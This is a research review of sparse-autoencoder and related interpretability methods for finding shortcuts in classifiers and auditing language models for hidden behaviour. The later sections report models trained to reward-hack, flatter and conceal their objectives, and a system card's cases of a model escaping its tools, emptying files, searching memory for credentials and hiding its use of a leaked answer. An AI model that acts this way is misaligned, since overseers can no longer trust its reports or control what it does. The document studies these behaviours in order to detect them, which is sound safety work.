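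Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, then judged classifiers of dog breeds. They rated how likely they would be to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others to find out for themselves. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions:

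- SmoothGrad, a heatmap of the pixels that matter to a prediction
- TCAV, which scores how much a class depends on concepts that the user has defined
- Influence functions, which rank the training images that most affected a prediction

These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
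| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not heard about shortcuts did not reject the faulty model, whichever explanation method they used. The explanations did make them less willing to recommend it, with a median rating of 3 instead of 4. For influence functions this was general doubt, since the sound model also got a 3. Only people who knew about the shortcut and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Small differences in this table deserve some caution, because people who knew about shortcuts but saw no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one.

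Of the three methods, TCAV is the most like sparse features, because it gives the user a list of named properties with a score for each. But someone has to define the properties first, a step that SAE features and sparse decision layers are meant to avoid. Heatmaps show where something matters but don't name it. Influence functions produce example images, like a feature's top activating examples, but these images explain one prediction and may not all share one property. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on these three methods but only indirect evidence about sparse features.

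Sparse features may do better on visible shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone using a heatmap to choose an image that contains the suspected artefact, so the user must already suspect one. If a model has a feature for hospital tags, the training images that activate it most will have tags, even if nobody thought to look for them. A background blur would be harder to find. Heatmaps and TCAV both struggled to show it even when the researchers tested for it directly, and a person could easily look at a set of blurred photographs and notice only the dogs.

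Heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. The researchers compared them with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. For dogs, heatmaps from the faulty model scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method. Heatmaps from the sound model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A highlighted tag therefore revealed almost nothing about whether the model used it. TCAV was less prone to this error.

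### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people miss it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple synthetic images of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could identify a remaining model as faulty or sound from a single explanation, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

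| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With heatmaps of the 3D shapes, the classifier was nearly always right even when the image came from an unaffected class and did not contain the artefact. Nothing in those heatmaps looked suspicious to a person. Adebayo and colleagues similarly found that, on hand X-rays without a tag, three of their four heatmap methods gave only weakly similar pictures for the faulty and the sound model. But a developer with only one model has no other heatmaps to compare these with.

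The reply is of limited practical use because its classifier was trained on 140 models, half of which had the artefact it was meant to detect. A developer who could build such a collection would already know what the shortcut was. The experiment shows that better tools might be possible, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people failed with the existing ones.

Extracted concepts, the closest of the three to sparse features, did worst in five of the six combinations of artefact and dataset. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the method returns only a few values per image. An SAE returns far more, so the result may not apply to SAEs.

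*BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) shows how an SAE can suggest a shortcut that nobody listed. The researchers trained one on Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects in pictures, and looked at the 64 objects that most activated each feature. One feature responded to hands and often fired when the model reported a knife or a mobile phone, sometimes when the object was unclear or missing. The model may therefore treat a hand as evidence of the things people hold. But the researchers did not ablate the feature, so it could also detect hands accurately without influencing the answer.

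### Using mistakes to choose which features to read

Looking through thousands of features for something odd takes too long. SAEfarer, a tool that Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) describe in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses the model's mistakes to rank them. Their example is a classifier that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, with an SAE of 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

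For every feature, the tool collects the articles in which at least one token activates it and builds a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts each combination of predicted and true class. The user chooses a combination, such as Sci/Tech articles that the model called Business, and the tool ranks features by the percentage of their articles that fall into it. Other settings cover all errors, or all errors involving one class. With invented numbers, the ranking might look like this:

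| Feature | Articles that activate it | Sci/Tech articles called Business | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual surname | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| Sales of video games | 200 | 30 (15%) | 36 (18%) |
| Share prices | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 150 (15%) |

The surname feature comes first in both rankings because of two mistakes that may well be chance. The share-price feature comes last, although it covers the most mistakes. A developer would probably learn most from the video-game feature, which is common enough to matter and has a high error rate. SAEfarer shows how often each feature fires and lets the user filter the list, which helps with rare features like the surname.

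The ranking also treats weak and strong activations alike. One feature in the news classifier fired most strongly on articles about nuclear weapons and more weakly on articles about international conflict in general. Its confusion matrix combines both kinds of article, so a developer who labelled it "nuclear weapons" might blame that topic for mistakes on other articles. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the rankings are correlational. If articles about video-game sales are hard to classify for any reason, a feature for that topic will rank highly even if the model doesn't use it. Ablating the feature on those articles would show whether the model uses it.

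Five PhD students who worked on interpretability tried the tool. After a tutorial and some practice, each explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". Several wanted to read whole articles because they couldn't tell from a short extract whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. Some found features they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own text.

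This pilot was a reasonable way to find problems with the interface. It can't show that the tool helps people find faults, because the classifier had no planted fault and nobody worked without the tool. The obvious baseline is to read the Sci/Tech articles that the model misclassified as Business. SAEfarer might still be faster when there are hundreds of such articles, since it groups them by what they have in common, but the pilot didn't measure this.

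### Searching the weights automatically

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find shortcuts without anyone reading through features or mistakes. They use a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rewrites the activations at one layer, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce part of the computation between layers. It turns the input of each layer into a few active features and uses them to predict the outputs of that layer and later ones. Its weights therefore describe how an early feature influences a later one, regardless of the image. For features *s* and *t*, the weight is

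$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{dec}^{s,l},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum combines what feature *s* writes to the layers between the two features, and the inner product measures how much of it feature *t* picks up.

To look for shortcuts, the researchers take a feature that strongly supports a class and check how often each earlier feature feeding into it fires on images of that class. They use three datasets to reduce the bias of any one. An earlier feature with a large weight is probably a proper part of the object if it fires often. If it rarely fires, the model relies on something that seldom accompanies the object, and the method reports it as a shortcut. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the researchers found "graffiti" as a shortcut for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had identified.

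The two supporting examples are promising, but they don't show how many of the method's candidates are wrong. The rule could flag a rare but legitimate sign of a class, such as an unusual colouring, because it also has a large weight and seldom fires. It could also miss a shortcut that accompanies nearly every image of the class, such as water behind ducks, which would look like a proper part of the object unless the datasets contained enough ducks elsewhere.

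Chen and colleagues also note that interference can produce large weights between unrelated features, particularly features that rarely fire together, which is close to the pattern the method looks for. When they map the model's general structure, they therefore multiply each weight by how often the two features fire together. Removing the ten features ranked highest by this map cut CLIP's accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes from 60% to 22%, while removing the top ten by unadjusted weight cut it to 48%. The adjusted map therefore identifies features that matter to the model, but a developer would still need to test each suspected shortcut separately.

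### Measuring the harm

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut. Waterbirds, a standard test for this problem, contains photographs of waterbirds, mostly on water, and landbirds, mostly on land. Suppose a test set has 475 waterbirds on water, 25 waterbirds on land, 475 landbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 950 of the 1,000 photographs, or 95%, but wrong on all 50 that show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

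*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies worst, in this case 0%. It rises only if the model improves on the photographs where the shortcut fails, so it is a good measure of a repair. To compute it, a developer must know the groups and have some labelled examples of each, so it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### Deleting concepts and retraining

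If each feature has a name, the simplest repair is to delete the ones the classifier shouldn't use. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested this with six people and two kinds of model. One, PIP-Net, is a prototype classifier whose concepts are sets of similar image patches. The other, Post-hoc CBM, uses CLIP to score how well an image matches each phrase in a list, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". The participants marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. They knew they were looking for shortcuts, so the study tests repair more than discovery.

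The researchers then compared several ways to use the marks. The figures are worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent.

| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 25.8 |
| Delete the marked concepts | 74.4 | 13.9 |
| Delete, then retrain as usual | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Delete, then retrain with reweighting | 74.2 | 55.6 |
| Delete, then retrain with altered images | 75.5 | 25.9 |
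| Delete, then retrain with both (CBDebug) | 79.4 | 51.9 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. One reason is that the model chose its other weights on the assumption that the deleted concepts would be there. Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" when this score is above zero:

$$\text{score} = 4 \times \text{water} + 1 \times \text{beak} - 2$$

Here "water" and "beak" are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and only waterbirds have the beak. A waterbird on water scores 3, which is correct, but a waterbird on land scores −1 and a landbird on water scores 2, which are both wrong. Deleting "water" fixes the landbirds on water. But every waterbird now scores −1, so the model gets all of them wrong, including the ones on water that it used to get right. The beak is enough to identify a waterbird, but its weight is too small to make the score positive.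 Enouen and Galhotra think that Post-hoc CBM was harmed more because it had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and so had fewer other concepts to use.

A second reason is that the remaining concepts can contain some of the same information. Sinha and Zhang (2025) call this *concept leakage* in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. They describe a study in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the models still gave values for it, which must have come from something else in the picture. If a score for "duck-like body" rises whenever there is water, deleting the "water" concept leaves part of the shortcut in place.

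Ordinary retraining doesn't solve the problem because the shortcut still helps predict the class in the training data. After the participants' deletions, Post-hoc CBM relied on the background again through concepts it had used less before, including "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, also changes the training data. It records how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts, then gives more weight to images in which those concepts don't match the usual class.

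To compute the weights, the method makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, which breaks any link between background and bird. A small classifier learns to estimate η, the probability that a given combination of label and concept scores comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of the image is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds with the opposite pattern. After shuffling, each of the four combinations should occur about 25 times. For a waterbird on land, η is 25/(25 + 5), or 0.83, and the weight is 5. For a waterbird on water, η is 25/(25 + 45), or 0.36, and the weight is 0.56. Each group now has a total weight of 25, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

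A few images with very large weights can make training unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the typical images, for example by mixing a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water while keeping the label. PIP-Net improved much only with both reweighting and altered images. For Post-hoc CBM, the whole gain came from reweighting.

The results for Post-hoc CBM had a standard deviation of about 16 points between sessions, both after deletion alone and after CBDebug, so the difference between 51.9% and 55.6% means little. The improvement over 25.8% is large enough to take seriously, though the model still misclassified nearly half of its worst group. On MetaShift, another dataset with a known shortcut, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 52.4% to 57.3% for PIP-Net and from 84.5% to 89.3% for Post-hoc CBM.

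Marking the phrases seems to have been the easy part, since CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds when a language model did it instead of the participants. In a test on photographs of faces, also with automatic marks, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A developer has to decide whether that trade is worthwhile. Other methods look for the affected groups without a list of concepts. Enouen and Galhotra argue that a person should still choose which cues to remove, because an expert may want to keep a background cue that will stay reliable wherever the model is used.

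### When the training data contain no exceptions

Reweighting depends on the five waterbirds on land. If every waterbird in the training data were on water, there would be no examples to give more weight. Marks and colleagues addressed this harder case with SHIFT, a method that edits the features inside a language model. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

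SHIFT first needs to know which SAE features affect the classifier's answers. Ablating each one separately would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effect from the slope of the classifier's error *m* with respect to the feature's value *a*:

$$m(a = 0) - m(a) \;\approx\; -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

If a feature has the value 2 and the slope is −0.3, removing the feature should raise the error by about 0.6. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages the slope at ten points between zero and the feature's value. They found 67 features with a substantial effect, examined each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Many of these responded to language associated with women or men. The researchers set those 55 to zero and, in a further version, also retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

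The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy in this table is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
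| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 SAE features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. After retraining, the classifier came within three points of one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. SHIFT also beat concept bottleneck probing, a simpler method that classifies each biography by how close the model's representation is to a list of concepts.

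The comparison with neurons is the best evidence in this section that sparse features themselves make a difference. The researchers tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then gave the neuron method an unfair advantage by using the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy. Worst-group accuracy still reached only 41.5%. Choosing SAE features the same way gave 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when the researchers chose features by interpreting them.

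Retraining on biased data helped with SHIFT, whereas it had led Post-hoc CBM to use the background again. This is probably because SHIFT had already removed most of the gender information from the classifier's input, as the gender accuracy of 52.0% suggests. The people who marked concepts in Post-hoc CBM had left other background concepts that the retrained classifier could use.

The experiment is still a favourable case for sparse features. The model is small, and pronouns and names are among the easiest features to recognise. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but the researchers designed the dataset and knew what the shortcut was. Someone who knew this could also try deleting pronouns and first names from the biographies before training, a simpler repair that the table doesn't include. A test with people who didn't know about the gender imbalance would be closer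 to the situation where SHIFT would be most valuable.

A similar edit worked less well with SAEs on images. Chen and colleagues tried this edit on a Waterbirds classifier built on CLIP. They kept the features that mattered on both water and land backgrounds, because features of the birds should matter on either, and replaced the rest with their average values. With an SAE, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose only from 48% to 53%, or to 56% with a BatchTopK SAE. With their transcoder it rose to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. SpLiCE, a method in which a person removes concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest", reached 60%. Removing the same number of random active features cut accuracy to 22%, so the result depended heavily on which features were removed.

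No person read the features in this procedure, which may partly explain why the SAEs did worse than in SHIFT. The procedure also starts from training images sorted by background, so the developer must already know the shortcut and which images show it. With that information, they could reweight the images directly.

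## Searching a language model for hidden behaviour

A developer looking for shortcuts in a classifier can start from its mistakes, but a language model that writes free text has no ready list of mistakes to start from. Suppose a chatbot slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy. Most of its answers are ordinary, nobody has marked the biased ones as errors, and the chatbot denies any bias when users ask. An investigator has to identify the tendency without knowing what kind to look for. Researchers call this search *alignment auditing*, and SAE features are one of several tools for it.

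Features might reveal a fault that nobody knew about or help explain one that people had already noticed. Both are useful, but only the first shows that features can find hidden behaviour.

### From active features to a hypothesis

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) train versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to have hidden behaviours. They then use a procedure to search for those behaviours.

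1. Run the model on 50 general questions and record its activations at one layer.
2. Use an SAE to list the 50 most active features at each token, with their labels.
3. Have a second language model discard features that track grammar and other low-level properties.
4. Discard tokens whose remaining features have no common theme, since these are probably noise.
5. Read what is left, guess at a behaviour, and talk to the model to test the guess.

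The filtering is necessary because the second step produces so many labels. If the questions average 20 tokens, there are 50 × 20 × 50 = 50,000 labels to read. The researchers tried several cut-offs for the fourth step and found that a low one left too much noise, while a high one removed too many useful tokens.

The conversation in the last step is necessary because an active feature doesn't prove that the model has a hidden behaviour. A feature for government regulation might be active because the model has unusual views on regulation, or just because the question mentioned rules. Steering or ablating the feature can show whether it affects the output, but the investigator first needs to know which behaviour to measure.

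Because the questions are the same for every model, this procedure may miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. One of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Neither the SAE nor any other tool that used the model's internals helped the investigator find this behaviour, perhaps because none of the general questions triggered it.

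### A blind game with human teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an *auditing game*. They trained a model to pursue a form of *reward hacking* (getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted) and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

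This shows that people can uncover a hidden objective without knowing in advance what it is, but the overall result provides little evidence about sparse features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes audits of this kind as combining behavioural probes, data analysis and SAE tools. Isolating the SAE's contribution would require teams whose access differed only in whether they had the SAE. Even then, four teams would be too few. If both teams with an SAE succeeded and only one of the two without it did, the difference could easily be chance.

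Access to the training data could also explain a team's success, because searching the data may reveal traces of the objective. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later gave the same model to AI agents, along with a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. They present their agents' ability to succeed without the training data as an advance on earlier work. It therefore remains unclear whether the human teams needed sparse features to win.

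### An agent as the investigator

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* instead uses an AI agent, which can start each investigation with no memory of the last. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and claiming that programs are complete solutions when they work only on the test cases.

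Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. A milder method used only examples of evasive answers, while a stricter one, KTO, also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

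The most successful tools changed how the agent prompted the model:

- *Text completion* has the model continue a piece of text instead of answering a question.
- *User sampling* has it write the user's next message.
- *Prefilling* makes its answer begin with words that the investigator chose.

Each had a basic version and an assisted version. In the assisted version, another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent received all the results.

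| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Basic versions of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAE features gave little benefit over chat alone on any of the four kinds of model. The five tools that used the model's internals had an average success rate of 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder method, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. But on models trained with KTO, they did between three and four percentage points worse than chat alone.

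Assisted text completion leads mostly because of its results on the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder training and 82.6% on those with KTO, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is likely to produce similar text when it continues a document. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that prompting beats SAE features on one kind of planted behaviour. No tool helped much on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, where nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

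### One success and one failure

SAE features did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular.

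Other tools did better on the same model. Assisted text completion and assisted prefilling each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded in 14. The researchers had also tuned their tools, including the SAE filter, on this model and eleven others, and they chose it to illustrate a success. The gain would probably be smaller on a new model.

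For the model that wrote programs for the test cases, the SAE surfaced useful features, but the agent didn't use them. One feature's label described the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model's programs worked on anything except the tests.

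Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool produces relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. One reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. They measured the quality of a tool's output by telling a language model the hidden behaviour and asking whether each piece of output pointed to it, then counting how often at least 10% of the pieces did. If an SAE returned 40 groups of features, four relevant groups would be enough, but the investigator would see all 40 without knowing which four mattered.

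A second reason is that extra information can distract the agent. With Petri summaries, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Steering towards honesty had a similar effect, because the steered models often produced false confessions.

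Agents also failed to use good tools, never trying basic text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Unused tools don't explain the failure with the programming model, where the agent had seen the relevant features. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so the results partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5. The benchmark doesn't show how well people would do with the same lists.

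### Planted faults and an accidental one

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a real fault might be more diffuse. But the test may be unfair to SAEs in one respect, because the SAE was made for the original Llama model and may lack features for dispositions that the later training introduced. All the main results also come from that one base model.

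The researchers also introduced a fault by accident, which made some models continue past the end of their answer and write the user's reply as well. They discovered it by having a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and look for unusual behaviour that nobody had planted. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO. It came from a bug in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

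The researchers found this previously unknown fault without using sparse features. They had a model read transcripts, then checked the training data. This is only one case, and the fault is obvious once someone reads the text, but it shows why audits that use features need to be compared with reading the outputs.

### A toxic persona

OpenAI's best-known use of SAE features began with a known fault. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice. For example, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted quick ways to make money.

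To explain this, the researchers compared the model before and after the training, a method they call *model diffing*. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out the behaviour and measured feature activations with an SAE that has 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the original model with each candidate, graded its answers for misalignment, and kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

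They labelled the strongest feature "toxic persona". Its top activating examples were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it suppressed the bad behaviour in the retrained models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice, along with the rest of their behaviour.

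The ranking alone would not have identified these features. The toxic persona feature had only the tenth-largest rise, and none of the nine above it made the final list. Others on the list ranked as low as 573rd. Wang and colleagues had to use steering to pick them out, and could grade the steered answers only because they knew what behaviour they were looking for. They acknowledge that the features explained a fault that was already known.

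The researchers also repeated the first step using only the training data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the 100 that rose the most. This is encouraging because a person can read 100 features, but they would still have to recognise the four that mattered, and the agent in *AuditBench* failed at that step.

Wang and colleagues also found a similar explanation without an SAE, by reading a model's written reasoning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering, for giving bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. They say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods for finding directions in the activations, but they didn't measure the difference.

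### A possible early warning

The best evidence that the toxic persona feature could reveal an unknown problem comes from models trained on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples contained insecure code or incorrect health advice, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which also scored 0% on the test.

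A developer who monitored this feature might therefore notice a problem before the usual test did. But the researchers chose the feature because it separated misaligned models from normal ones, so it may not respond to other kinds of fault. The developer would also need to know how often it gives false alarms across many ordinary training runs.

Reading the training data is a simple alternative. Each dataset had 6,000 examples. If 5% were bad, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 0.6% chance of containing none of them. But reviewers might not recognise subtly wrong health advice, so the feature could be more useful there. The experiment didn't compare the two methods.

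In a follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several related to helpful assistant characters, and steering showed that they contributed to good behaviour. A developer who looked only at features whose activation rose would miss this part of the explanation.

### Tracing bad answers to features

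Model diffing needs a similar model without the fault, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both problems by working with a single model. They collect prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. They then use slopes, as SHIFT does, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the bad answer compared with the good one.

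For an answer *C*, let *L* be the model's loss, which is lower when the model considers *C* more likely. Let $a_t$ be the activations at token *t* of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activations over many prompts, $d_i$ the decoder column of feature *i*, and $g_t$ the slope of the loss with respect to the activations. The estimated contribution, or *attribution*, is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

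This approximates how much the loss would rise if the feature's direction were at its average level. Suppose that level is 1, the actual level is 3, and the slope of the loss for the bad answer is −0.5. The attribution is −0.5 × (1 − 3) = 1, so the feature made the bad answer more likely. If the slope for the good answer is 0.1, its attribution is −0.2. The feature's score for this token is the difference, 1.2, and the researchers average these scores over tokens and pairs of answers. A feature that is equally active but has no effect on either answer scores zero. The estimate is less reliable if the slope changes much between the two levels.

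The researchers tested the method on two faults, using 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, steering with the 100 features with the highest attribution scores changed the behaviour more, on average, than steering with the 100 ranked highest by model diffing.

The same feature ranked first for both faults, and it had the strongest effect when the researchers steered normal models towards either behaviour. GPT-5 described the text that activated the feature as long political arguments, but described the answers produced by steering with it as provocative and aggressive. The researchers labelled it "provocative". Someone who had read only the activating text might have labelled it "politics" and missed its connection to the faults.

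This method again explained known faults, because it needs someone to separate the bad answers from the good ones. The experiments show that attribution works better than model diffing for choosing which SAE features to inspect. They didn't compare attribution with methods that don't use an SAE, or measure whether it helped developers fix the faults sooner.

### Inspecting models before release

Some companies now also inspect features when testing models before release. Anthropic did this to monitor training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's 2026 system card (the company's published account of its tests). The researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking. They flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active in it than in 99% of a comparison set. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts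 and removed those where, for example, Claude was only writing fiction about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

The filtering is as important as the features, because each feature's threshold is set so that about 1% of ordinary transcripts will exceed it. With 20 features and 100,000 transcripts, this could produce up to 20,000 flags.

In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. In another, features for stealth and bypassing security were active while the model found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given. A third transcript revealed a bug in a training exercise, which lacked the tool the model needed to delete files. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it planned this.

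These are the clearest cases in which sparse features alerted developers to faults, and Anthropic says it corrected some of the training problems the features revealed. The researchers had specified most of the concepts in advance, so the faults were new examples of behaviour they were already worried about. The suspicious actions were also visible in the transcripts, and the published examples don't show how many a language model reading the same text would have missed.

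Anthropic also used features to study misconduct it already knew about. In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. The model used the answer without saying so and wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The text already revealed that the model hid its use of the answer, and the features suggested that it had found the answer by accident.

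Raising a feature for bad behaviour did not always increase that behaviour. In another session, the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials. Lowering a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour, but so did raising the feature, because the model then refused the task as unsafe. A developer who saw the feature active during the search might wrongly conclude that it had caused the search.

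Anthropic had less success using features to explain how training had changed the model's behaviour. The effect of a feature often changed during training, so a change in its activation didn't explain much. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands sometimes worked better, and found examples that had directly reinforced the unwanted actions.

### From lists of features to written explanations

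Anthropic has since made more use of the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. Like an SAE, it compresses activations and reconstructs them, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of active features. One language model writes the text to describe the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from it. The researchers argue that SAE features can have gaps in coverage and take extra work to interpret. The written explanations are easier to read but often include false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens.

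The tool helped explain a known fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Its explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

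SAE features still served as a check on the written explanations. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the result of a calculation although its calculator had returned 492, the explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An SAE feature for "ends with 91" was active before the model used the calculator, which supported this.

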